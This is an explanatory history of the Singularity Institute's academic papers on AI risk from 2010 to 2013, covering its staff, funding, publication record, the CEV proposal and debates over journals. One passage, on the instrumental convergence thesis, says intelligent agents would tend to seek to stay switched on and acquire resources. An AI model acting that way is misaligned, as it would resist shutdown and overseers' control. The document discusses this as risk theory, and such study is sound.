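# The Singularity Institute's Academic Papers on AI Risk, 2010–2013: Purposes, Arguments and Effects

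## The institute, its argument and its publications up to 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small non-profit in California whose staff studied the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For its first decade it published its arguments mostly on web pages, blogs and mailing lists. Between 2010 and 2013 its staff and collaborators rewrote some of that material as conference papers, journal articles and chapters in academic books, hoping to gain credibility and to interest academics in the problem. People at the institute disagreed about whether this was worth the effort. The papers' effects are hard to measure, partly because so much else was happening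 at the same time.

### Staff and money

Holden Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several of the institute's people in February 2011 and took notes. The institute had four full-time employees: Michael Vassar, the president, on about $60,000 a year; Yudkowsky on $80,000; Anna Salamon on $36,000; and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, on about $50,000. It also gave room and board to a changing group of visiting fellows, many of them students, and paid a few of them $1,500 a month.

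The staff told Karnofsky that they spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from the investor Peter Thiel. These rough figures look low against the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which show 2010 revenue of $914,898 and spending of $644,669. About $159,000 of that revenue came from programmes, which then meant the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual public conference. By 2012 revenue had reached $1.63 million and spending $1.31 million. For *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor went through the earlier tax forms and found that a few large donors supplied most of the money, rather than the broad base of small donors he had expected. He also found that the institute had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than three years of Salamon's salary.

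The people who matter most for the papers are these:

- Yudkowsky, a research fellow, had written most of the institute's early theory. He had also written the "Sequences", a long run of essays on rationality. Most of them first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and moved afterwards to LessWrong, the community website that the institute started in 2009. In early 2011 he was turning those essays into books.
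- Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an unpaid intern in April 2011, became a salaried researcher at the end of that summer and was executive director before the year was out. He had recently quit an IT job to write about Friendly AI.
- Anna Salamon, a research fellow, was working with Shulman in early 2011 on getting the group's ideas into academic outlets.
- Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote most of the conference papers of 2009 and 2010 as a volunteer, and the institute hired him as a researcher in 2011.
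- Kaj Sotala was a visiting fellow in 2010, then a paid remote researcher, and joined the staff as a research fellow in late 2012.
- Louie Helm, a volunteer who became director of development in 2011, talked Muehlhauser into applying and later wrote a chapter with him.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. He was never on the institute's staff but co-wrote several papers with people who were.

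The research associates were a looser group. They drew no salary, but the institute explained in *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* that it would pay for things such as travel to conferences where they presented relevant work. The arrangement was attractive because it provided some extra research for almost no extra money. In a July 2012 review, *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser reported that the institute had added half a dozen associates in a year and hired nearly a dozen remote researchers. The staff themselves still did little research on AI risk. In mid-2012 this took up roughly 40% of Shulman's time, a quarter of Muehlhauser's and nearly all of Sotala's, while Yudkowsky was busy helping to launch a separate organisation for teaching rationality.

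Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Salamon and Shulman did not have doctorates, though Ben Goertzel, who held the title of director of research in 2009, had one in mathematics. As a result, almost nobody on the payroll had been through the usual training in writing for referees. The institute did not try to hide its staff's lack of doctorates. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, in December 2011, Muehlhauser told possible recruits, "We don't need you to have a Ph.D.", and added that he did not care whether they worked at Princeton or a community college.

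### The argument

The institute's case started from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that did it better than human engineers could design a still better machine, or rewrite itself, and the improved version could do the same again. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion* and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Vassar wrote that such agents could do unprecedented good if their programmers gave them stable, beneficial goals. The worry is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom made this point in a 2012 paper, whose abstract Muehlhauser reprinted in the post *Three new papers on AI risk*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His *instrumental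 convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones. The usual examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. So a machine could do people great harm without malice, and its designers would have to get its goals right before the explosion began, because they might not get a second attempt.

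The claim about speed and the claim about goals need separate support, because someone can accept that a very intelligent machine might have terrible goals and still doubt that machines would improve themselves quickly.

People at the institute often used *singularity* to mean the intelligence explosion, though elsewhere the word covers almost any rapid technological change. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. His 2004 proposal for those goals, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), was that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He also developed *timeless decision theory* (TDT), a theory of rational choice that circulated for years as a draft.

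Academics working on related questions mostly called their field *machine ethics*, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. In his March 2011 post *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser said he had read about 80% of its literature. He thought that on the most important questions the field had not yet reached the point Yudkowsky had reached around 2001. There was little reason to expect it to have done so, given where Yudkowsky's work appeared. The August 2011 strategic plan gave six examples of the institute's "foundational publications", including CEV, TDT and a 2010 paper by Shulman. Only one of the six, a book chapter from 2008, appears in Muehlhauser's later list of the institute's peer-reviewed work.

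Much more had never been written up. In *Is community-collaborative article production possible?* Muehlhauser recalled his surprise at finding 30 to 60 papers' worth of material in blog posts, mailing-list threads and people's heads. (In the December 2011 video he had estimated 30 to 40.) Work on decision theory, for instance, began in a few of Yudkowsky's blog posts, moved to a workshop and then to a mailing list, and continued there without anyone submitting it to a journal. Writing papers took a lot of staff time for an organisation this size. Muehlhauser estimated that one substantial review article could take 150 to 800 hours, and 800 hours is about five months of full-time work for one person.

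### What counts as peer-reviewed

A conference paper is short and its authors write to a deadline. A programme committee sends it to a few reviewers, who read it within weeks. The committee then accepts or rejects it, with little room for revision. In computer science, the best conferences carry about as much weight as journals. Philosophy conferences carry much less, and their organisers often accept a talk based on an abstract.

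A journal article goes to referees who can demand changes over several rounds. Muehlhauser estimated the delay at four months to two years. In most fields, including philosophy, journal articles count more than other publications when universities hire and promote.

An edited volume is a book of chapters by different authors. The editors choose the topic, invite or select the contributors and organise any review of the chapters. That review can be strict, but editors need enough chapters to make a book and often know the contributors, so a chapter generally ranks below an article in a good journal. A preprint is a version of a paper that the author puts online before formal publication, and it may have had no review.

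Two of Muehlhauser's statements about the institute's publications are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In March 2011 he wrote that the institute had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals". In 2012 he counted five peer-reviewed publications for the years 2000 to 2011, but none of them is a journal article. Three are chapters by Yudkowsky in edited volumes. The other two are papers in the proceedings of AGI-11, the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, which met in August 2011, after the first statement.

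Yudkowsky also knew editors of the books that contained the three chapters. Goertzel, who later became the institute's director of research, co-edited the book with the earliest chapter, and Bostrom co-edited the book with the other two. Acceptance by editors who knew Yudkowsky is weaker evidence of outside approval than acceptance by a journal whose editors had never heard of him, though the review may still have been rigorous.

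Muehlhauser's five also exclude the papers that Shulman and others gave in 2009 and 2010 at the European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy (ECAP and APCAP). He gave no reason, but he probably did not regard acceptance there as full peer review.

### The record, year by year

The table covers the main conference papers of 2009 and 2010 and everything on Muehlhauser's lists for the years up to 2012. "Staff" means someone who was a salaried employee when the paper came out, "associate" means an unpaid research associate, and "academic" means someone with a university post. A few people fit more than one category.

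| Year | Paper | Authors | Venue | In Muehlhauser's counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Levels of Organization in General Intelligence | Yudkowsky (staff) | Chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence* | One of the five |
| 2008 | Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks | Yudkowsky (staff) | Chapter, *Global Catastrophic Risks* | One of the five |
| 2008 | Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk | Yudkowsky (staff) | Chapter, *Global Catastrophic Risks* | One of the five |
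| 2009 | Changing the Frame of AI Futurism | Salamon (staff), Steve Rayhawk and three others from the institute's circle | Conference, ECAP | Not counted |
| 2009 | Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions | Shulman (volunteer) | Conference, ECAP | Not counted |
| 2009 | Machine Ethics and Superintelligence | Shulman (volunteer), Henrik Jonsson (fellow) | Conference, APCAP | Not counted |
| 2009 | Which Consequentialism? | Shulman (volunteer), Nick Tarleton (fellow) | Conference, APCAP | Not counted |
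| 2010 | Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity | Shulman (volunteer), Anders Sandberg (academic, FHI) | Conference, ECAP | Not counted |
| 2011 | Learning What to Value | Daniel Dewey (associate) | Conference, AGI-11 | One of the five |
| 2011 | Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures | Yudkowsky (staff) | Conference, AGI-11 | One of the five |
| 2012 | How Hard is Artificial Intelligence? | Shulman (staff), Bostrom (academic, FHI) | Journal of Consciousness Studies | Announced, appeared |
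| 2012 | Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads and Digital Minds | Sotala (remote researcher, then staff) | International Journal of Machine Consciousness | Announced, appeared |
| 2012 | Coalescing Minds | Sotala, Harri Valpola (academic) | International Journal of Machine Consciousness | Announced, appeared |
| 2012 | Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence | Roman Yampolskiy (academic, former visiting fellow), Joshua Fox (associate) | Topoi (a philosophy journal) | Announced, appeared |
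| 2012 | How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to | Stuart Armstrong (academic, FHI), Sotala | Conference, Beyond AI | Added later |
| 2012 | A Representation Theorem for Decisions About Causal Models | Dewey (associate) | Conference, AGI-12 | Added later |
| 2012 | Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors | Bill Hibbard (associate and academic) | Conference, AGI-12 | Added later |
| 2012 | Decision Support for Safe AI Design | Hibbard (associate and academic) | Conference, AGI-12 | Added later |
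| 2013 | Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import | Muehlhauser, Salamon (staff) | Chapter, *Singularity Hypotheses* | Announced for 2012, slipped |
| 2013 | The Singularity and Machine Ethics | Muehlhauser, Helm (staff) | Chapter, *Singularity Hypotheses* | Announced for 2012, slipped |
| 2013 | Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model | Yampolskiy (academic), Fox (associate) | Chapter, *Singularity Hypotheses* | Announced for 2012, slipped |
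| 2014 | The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom (academic, FHI), Yudkowsky (staff) | Chapter, *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* | Announced for 2012, slipped |

### Papers that came late or not at all

The institute had trouble getting planned papers into print well before 2012. According to MIRI, donors met a $100,000 target in 2010 for a "Singularity Research Challenge", whose plan included a list of specific papers. By June 2011 the results were patchy. A conference had accepted a paper on how to contain a superintelligence, but the organisers then cancelled the event. One writer never delivered a paper on philanthropy and AI risk, and the person who took it over had not finished. Two papers that donors had funded before the Challenge, meant for a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, had uncertain prospects because the issue had fallen through. A successful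 special issue might have made Muehlhauser's March 2011 remark out of date fairly soon.

In 2012 Muehlhauser announced that the institute's fellows and associates had eight peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year, compared with five in all previous years combined. In the July review he repeated the comparison as an accomplishment of the year, although several of the papers were not yet out. He later added in an update that four of the eight had appeared and four had moved to 2013, which he blamed on "the endless delays of the academic publishing world".

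All four papers that appeared were journal articles, and all four that were delayed were book chapters. This somewhat undercuts Muehlhauser's complaint that journals are slow, but three of the delayed chapters belonged to the same book, and two late books are too few to establish a general rule. *Singularity Hypotheses* has a 2012 copyright date, and bibliographies often list its chapters under that year. Shulman was also considering a chapter of his own. The editors' website for the book carried his abstract, under the heading *Carl Shulman, Singularity Institute of Artificial Intelligence*, on how military advantage could draw states into an AI arms race, but none of Muehlhauser's lists includes such a chapter.

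The boast still came true, because four conference papers that were not on the original list came out in 2012 and brought the total back to eight, but the mix of authors changed. Muehlhauser had announced four papers by the salaried staff alone, as many as they had produced from 2000 to 2011. Only one of those four, Shulman's article with Bostrom, came out in time. The updated list still shows four papers by research fellows, but Sotala, who became a fellow only late in the year, wrote or co-wrote the other three.

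Journal articles alone give a cleaner comparison, with none up to the end of 2011 and four in 2012. That is a substantial change for an organisation of this size, and the people it employed in early 2011 contributed little to it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote one of the four with Fox, an associate of the institute. Sotala wrote or co-wrote two, and Shulman wrote the other with an Oxford professor. Most of the outside academics in the table already knew the institute. Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong worked at FHI, Yampolskiy had been a visiting fellow at the institute, and Hibbard was an associate. The exception was Valpola, a Finnish neuroscientist.

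Muehlhauser was more cautious in his list for 2013, describing the papers on it as "(supposedly) forthcoming". At least one new item, a short piece with Bostrom for the philosophy magazine *Think*, did not come out until 2014. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute had already asked donors to support a change from "a movement-building phase into a research phase" and reported on a week of Friendly AI mathematics. The chapters that Muehlhauser, Salamon and Helm had written to introduce the subject to academics therefore reached print as the institute was turning to research.

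## The case for writing papers

Muehlhauser made the fullest case for academic papers. In March 2011, shortly before he joined the institute, he wrote a long post urging it to publish in journals and explaining how to do so. He had never published in a philosophy journal himself and said he was mostly repeating the advice of people who had. In June 2012, by then the institute's executive director, he listed his reasons again in reply to a critic who thought papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI.

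He expected papers to attract able people to the problem, make the institute more credible and improve its thinking. A paper can recruit someone only if the right person reads it, but it can help the institute's reputation among people who never open it, and writing it can improve the author's thinking even if nobody reads it.

### What Muehlhauser expected papers to do

Muehlhauser's 2011 example of someone papers might help recruit was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in machine ethics. Lokhorst may never have heard of Yudkowsky, or may not have wanted to risk his time on work whose author had not bothered with peer review. By 2012 Muehlhauser had extended the point to busy people in general, writing that famous scientists receive a few purported unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and that peer review helps them decide what to ignore. He also thought many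 clever people would rather read a paper than a blog post, because papers are usually better organised and point to related work.

This is plausible, but he offered little public evidence for it. He said papers had drawn people in before. When the critic asked who, he named two people, both drawn in by a paper of Bostrom's. He said he was still collecting data and didn't have permission to share the rest.

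The institute also spent a lot of time explaining itself. People kept asking why programmers couldn't simply tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and a proper answer meant reading dozens of interdependent blog posts full of unfamiliar words. Muehlhauser wanted short answers with citations. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter previously announced as *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, later gave one: a machine that maximised pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single pleasant experience for ever. In 2012 Muehlhauser also argued that papers could spare the staff some conversations, since they could not talk at length with every clever person who took an interest. He conceded that a scholarly wiki might do this job better than papers.

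His first reason in 2011 was money. He wrote that many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more if it produced journal articles. The institute relied on a few large donors, so impressing one or two more could have paid for a lot of writing, though the existing ones had given without seeing any journal articles. He also thought the institute's views would look less "cult-like" in journals. In the 2012 list, the point about donors became a broader one about prestige, which mattered to many of the people the institute cared about. The list also had a new reason, which was to show that the staff could do serious research. Outsiders could hardly judge work that Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff had done in secret, and a month of blog posts would not convince most of them either.

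Muehlhauser also expected publishing to improve the institute's work. In 2011 he hoped it would invite criticism, some of it valid, and that the institute could then correct its views. In 2012 he put more weight on the discipline of writing a paper, which he thought more or less forces the author to be clear and to connect each claim to existing research. He complained that in a long online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, every other paragraph had five possible interpretations and readers had no references to check. Reviewers had sent him both useful and useless comments on his own two book chapters, and he thought that using the useful ones had made both chapters much better.

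He did not expect new research to happen in papers. When he drew up the 2012 list, he did not think to include original research.

He wanted certain people to think the institute credible enough to read and argue with, but said he did not care about its "average prestige in academia". He named some of these people in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, part of his June 2012 series *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*: Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who wanted to simulate a brain. He proposed to approach such researchers with introductory papers and personal conversations.

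His attitude to journals fits this aim. If an editor demanded 30 hours of changes that the authors thought pointless, they would take the paper elsewhere. Most academics can't do that, because their careers depend on particular journals. The institute also put its papers on its own website, where, he said, far more people read them than in the journals. He mainly needed journals so that the papers would count as peer-reviewed, and a modest journal was enough for that.

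### Rewriting CEV for philosophers

Much of the March 2011 post was practical advice. Unknown authors should find a co-author with a university post and a long publication record, if possible. They should read hundreds of articles to pick up the style, send a third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses, and try less prestigious journals first. Someone with brilliant ideas but no patience for the literature could team up with someone who enjoyed reading it. As an example, Muehlhauser imagined that he and Yudkowsky were rewriting the 2004 paper on CEV for a journal.

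*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduced its main term, *volition*, with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A, so you choose box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense you want box B, and Yudkowsky called this your volition. Someone who gave you box A would not really be helping you.

Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. They would say that you desire the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, because you wrongly believe the diamond is in it. You would want box B if you were fully informed, so box B is the object of your *informed desire*. A journal paper would be expected to use one version of this vocabulary and cite the philosophers who use it, such as David Sobel, who had written one of the major papers on the subject.

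Separating means from ends also shows that Yudkowsky's extrapolation covers changes in values, because it includes what people would want if they had become better people and had "grown up farther together". You still want the diamond after learning where it is, but you might not care about diamonds if you had grown up in different company. Muehlhauser thought that using one word for both kinds of change, without justification, would keep the paper out of mainstream journals. The difference matters because a person might be glad to have an AI correct his factual mistakes and still object to its acting on values he does not yet hold. Yudkowsky explained each part of his definition separately, with its own examples, so he had not simply confused the two. But his readers had to work out that they could accept one part and reject another.

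Other changes were smaller. "Spread" would become "uncertainty", and "muddle" would become "inconsistency" or "incoherence". The paper would open with the existing work on how to give machines ethical goals, which in 2004 came to about two dozen publications. The field had no settled name, so the paper would have to choose among "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and Yudkowsky's own "Friendly AI", and define the term it chose. Where Yudkowsky relied on readers' intuitions that human wishes are complicated, the paper would cite neuroscientists who study pleasure and desire. It could introduce new terms only after stating the problem in the usual language and arguing that this language was inadequate.

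Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already presented Yudkowsky's idea as an answer to the machine ethicists' question of what goals to give intelligent machines. Muehlhauser and Helm went further. They started from desires about one's own desires, such as a woman's wish that she didn't want cake, and placed CEV among what philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, citing work on them since the 1970s. They also listed open problems, including whose values to extrapolate and whether anyone could compute the result, and said that the "grown up farther together" condition looked especially vulnerable.

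The main gain from translation is that people can find objections that already exist. This happened almost at once. When Muehlhauser mentioned idealised preference theories in the discussion of his 2011 post, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, searched for the term and found that some of his own objections to Yudkowsky were standard ones. Later Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 took four objections that Sobel had published in 1994 and tried them on CEV. Sobel's target was the theory that something is good for you if an ideal version of you, fully informed and perfectly rational, would advise you to pursue it. His objections were these:

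- A person's outlook changes over time, so there are many ideal versions, and their advice may conflict.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil your judgement of the next. The advisor would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and remember them all at the end. The recovered memories might then distort the advisor's judgement.
- The same process might drive the advisor insane.
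- An advisor accustomed to near-perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answered with an idea of Bostrom's. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament that votes and makes trades. Voting gives the AI a way to combine conflicting advice, and no version has to live every life, which removes the worries about amnesia. The advisors might still look down on ordinary lives.

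Yudkowsky replied to that last objection in the comments on the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He noted that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so an advisor who judged this way would see ordinary life as an enormous loss. But judging by gains and losses also leads people into inconsistent choices, so an AI would have to remove this feature anyway before it could derive a usable set of preferences. Yudkowsky made this new argument about CEV because someone had put the proposal in terms that let a 1994 paper apply to it. He learned less from the first objection, which he had been aware of since 2004.

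Translation can also lose meaning. Yudkowsky's *spread* covers cases in which nobody can predict what you would want, whether because of quantum randomness, unknown facts or calculations too long to perform. "Uncertainty" fits the unknown facts and can also describe the other two, but it suggests that more information would help, and more information does not remove quantum randomness. In Yudkowsky's proposal, when spread and muddle are too high, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

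Muehlhauser offered no replacement for a third term, *distance*, meaning how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated wishes to you as you are now. Yudkowsky wanted positive instructions to lose force much faster than warnings as distance increased. On this view, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, an AI should take this as a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but hardly as a reason to fill everyone's life with them. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted Yudkowsky's definition of CEV in full, but did not mention distance or this asymmetry in their account of value extrapolation.

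Readers may also mistake CEV for an answer to a different question. Full-information theories usually try to define what is good for a person, so a philosopher can refute one with a single convincing counterexample. CEV is a method an AI might use to find out roughly what people value. It can survive some errors, but programmers must be able to turn it into a computation. Yudkowsky explained this with a chess comparison in his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Someone writing a chess program can't use advice to make wise and well-informed moves, because they need a test that a computer can apply to a position. Muehlhauser and crazy88 had drawn the same distinction near the start of their post, so a careful translator can preserve it.

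Yudkowsky had some reason to be wary. In an earlier essay, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he responded to a professional philosopher who had summarized his view of morality as what one would do if "fully informed". Yudkowsky thought the philosopher had missed the point, so he tried to explain the view again from the beginning.

Most of these losses are omissions that more explanation could fix, but journals limit the space. In *Funding Good Research*, Muehlhauser described a $20,000 grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. According to the discussion there, she had to fit about 200 pages of material into a journal paper of 20 or 30 pages.

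### What a dollar spent on papers might buy

Muehlhauser did not quantify these benefits, but others tried. Participants in the institute's Rationality Minicamp, a 2011 workshop, spent an evening estimating how much a dollar could reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One of them published the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. A later comment stressed that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the institute did not advocate it.

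The participants assumed that one researcher, chosen at random from the field, would have the key insight that makes AI possible, and that humanity's survival would depend on whether that researcher took safety seriously. The task was therefore to persuade as many researchers as possible. Blog posts had already persuaded the easiest, and the hardest would need years of friendship with someone who cared. The researchers in between would change their minds if they saw plenty of good papers, by many different authors, in machine learning and computer science journals.

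The model has three variables:

- *A* is the probability that AI destroys humanity if nobody changes researchers' minds. The participants put it at 10%. (They defined it as the probability that someone creates an AI at all, but the calculation makes sense only with the narrower meaning.)
- *R* is the share of all researchers who don't take safety seriously now but would do so after a hundred good papers. They put it at 30%.
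- *C* is the cost of one really good paper. They put it at $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year.

A hundred papers give a chance of *R* that the decisive researcher is a convert, so they reduce the risk by *A* × *R*. They cost 100 × *C*. Therefore:

risk reduction per dollar = (*A* × *R*) / (100 × *C*)

By the participants' figures, the hundred papers would cost $10 million and reduce the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points. That is a reduction of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. Multiplied by the 7 billion people then alive, it gives 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The published post mistakenly has "a little over two", which made the case look ten times weaker than the model implied. The $10 million was more than seven times what the institute spent in 2012, and at that year's rate of eight papers, a hundred would have taken over twelve years.

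The post's author found even the lower figure suspiciously large, but thought papers would remain an extraordinarily good deal unless the estimate fell by a further factor of at least a thousand, and could find no reason to cut it that much. Commenters offered reasons for a fair part of that reduction. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who worries about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build a safe AI. At most, he might give up his project, and the next researcher would destroy the world instead. Shulman added that careful projects tend to be slower than reckless ones, and so are less likely to win. GuySrinivasan suggested dividing the benefit by about 10 because a rival might finish before the careful researcher, and by about another 30 because most converts would believe in safety without managing to act on it well. Together, these two adjustments cut the estimate from 21 lives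 per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life.

The model also leaves out the benefit that papers might lead academics to work on Friendly AI themselves. One reply to Yudkowsky raised this possibility, adding that universities had far more clever people than the institute would ever employ. Recruiting academics was much closer to what Muehlhauser wanted from papers than making AI builders more careful.

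The papers would still be a bargain at $14 per life, but that estimate depends heavily on *R*, and the participants gave no evidence for the 30% figure. One commenter asked whether anyone had ever got an academic discipline to take up a neglected subject by paying for a batch of papers. The only example anyone offered was the tobacco industry, which had paid the psychologist Hans Eysenck to study links between personality and cancer. This is a poor precedent, since the companies wanted to confuse a question that scientists were already studying.

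Dividing by 100 also assumes that every paper deserves an equal share of the credit. A commenter doubted that anyone could write a hundred good papers on the subject, and asked what an eleventh would add after ten had urged AI researchers to be careful. The reply was that later papers could deal with technical questions, such as whether a particular design keeps its goals stable. That may be right, but those papers would probably persuade different people than the first ten would, and perhaps fewer. Shulman pointed out that well-publicized bad work could damage a young field, so some papers might do harm. Others might be worth far more than average. In the discussion of *Funding Good Research*, a commenter guessed that one paper by Briggs would get more attention from philosophers than dozens by other people. Her grant was a fifth of what the model assumes a paper costs.

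Muehlhauser's own view of persuasion also suggests a lower figure for *R*. In 2012 he wrote that individual articles don't generally persuade people to care about AI risk, because everyone has different objections and no single article can answer them all. He thought papers mostly helped people who already accepted the premises, or were open to them, but had not noticed what followed. He thought others were persuaded through conversations and friendships, if at all. A hundred articles can answer more objections than one, but only for someone willing to keep reading. If they convinced 0.3% of researchers instead of 30%, the cost per life would rise to about $1,400 with GuySrinivasan's two discounts. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that could settle which percentage was more accurate.

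## The case against journals, and the other routes proposed

Muehlhauser changed his mind within weeks. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the institute was based, and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a list of four points, some new to him and some he now found more persuasive. He wrote that work Yudkowsky and Bostrom had put on their own websites seemed to have received more attention and had more effect than comparable work in journals. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and they had to get past biased reviewers and a general dislike of new ideas. He added that it was easier to work with established academics, as Shulman was doing. When someone asked whether he would write a proper argument, Muehlhauser said he probably wouldn't take the time.

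Muehlhauser said more in December 2011, in a video he recorded just after becoming executive director. He explained that writers spend most of their time on an article after the journal has accepted it, when the main ideas are already on paper. (He probably meant after the first favourable response, since authors usually do their heaviest revision before final acceptance.) Those dozens of hours of "tweaking" left less time for new safety strategies and working papers. Reviewers also disliked anything that sounded weird, as much of the institute's subject matter did. Publication could then take up to two years. Academics who want tenure have to put up with all this, but nobody at the institute was trying to get it.

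The argument looks strongest in light of the backlog. Muehlhauser allowed 150 to 800 hours for a review article. At that rate, the 30 to 40 papers waiting to be written would have taken between 4,500 and 32,000 hours, or roughly two to sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Many of them would have been shorter than a review, so the lower end is more likely. But the staff had little time for research, and if the problem was as urgent as they believed, they could hardly justify using much of that time on referees' comments. A working paper on the institute's website would get the ideas out sooner.

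Muehlhauser offered the Polymath Project as a model, reading out a passage about it from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had almost certainly solved a harder problem than the one he had set. Muehlhauser thought the institute had already done something similar, though more slowly, with decision theory.

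The comparison supports his case less than he suggested. Gowers and Terence Tao, who joined in, had both won Fields Medals. Mathematicians already agreed that the problem was worth solving, whereas the institute still had to convince most academics that its problem existed. The Polymath group found its proof on a blog but still wanted a journal to check it. The group wrote up the proof, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals in the field, published it in 2012.

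Readers of the April post had made much the same point about preprints. Bostrom had presumably gone on to publish the papers he put online, so his website's popularity was no reason to skip journals. A mathematician said that people in his field were slightly more likely to look at a preprint once a major journal had accepted it. Another reader found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two 2008 chapters had overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in citations. Citations measure only academic attention, but the papers were meant for academics. Shulman, Muehlhauser's example of the alternative, added that he favoured publishing in mainstream venues.

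These replies show that journals add something, but not that they add enough to justify the time they take. In the video, Muehlhauser said he was glad that FHI published in journals, because prestige helps draw attention to neglected subjects, and that the institute should sometimes do so too when it took little effort and caused little delay. One of the April commenters had proposed a policy under which FHI would write for journals and the institute would not.

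### Eleven objections and the replies

In June 2012 a LessWrong contributor gave eleven reasons why academic papers were a bad forum for discussion. Muehlhauser largely agreed with the conclusion. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science. They had covered more than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. He said nobody was waiting for papers before advancing the theory, and that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts, one for journals and one against. He and the contributor disagreed about whether papers were worth writing for other reasons.

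The first complaint was delay. Muehlhauser replied that most of the institute's papers drew on mailing lists and blog posts, and that the staff usually posted a preprint as soon as they had written one. That is a good answer about the spread of ideas, but any gain in the institute's reputation would still be delayed, because a paper doesn't count as peer-reviewed until reviewers have accepted it.

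The critic also complained that people outside universities can't access most academic publications. Muehlhauser had the stronger argument here, because the institute and Bostrom both put their papers online for free. One commenter said that a PDF put him off nearly as much as a paywall. Muehlhauser had already looked into the cost of making web-page versions and decided that the institute had better uses for the money.

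The critic's third point was that virtually nobody reads most academic publications. Muehlhauser agreed that this was true of the journals themselves, and the critic then asked why the institute bothered with journals if its readers came through the website. Commenters answered this better than Muehlhauser did. They said that academics would rather cite a journal article than a web page, and that once an idea has entered the literature, other people can pass it on without the institute's help. The critic was right that few people read most journals, but a journal version can still be useful.

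The fourth objection was more serious. Most of the institute's recent papers contained informal philosophical arguments, with no experiments or theorems, and the critic could not remember ever accepting such an argument because of a paper. Muehlhauser warned against generalising from one example. He was slowly surveying the people most active in reducing existential risk, and a good number said they had been greatly influenced by Yudkowsky's 2008 chapters or Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper on why preventing human extinction matters so much. The critic replied that thousands of arguments accepted over a lifetime were not one example, and Muehlhauser accepted the point.

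His unpublished survey was still better evidence than one person's memory. But it covered only people who had already joined the cause, so it could not show how many others had read the same texts without being persuaded. All three texts also came from two authors and dated from 2008 or earlier. If anything, they suggest that a few exceptional papers matter a great deal, which does little to justify working through a backlog of 30 or 40.

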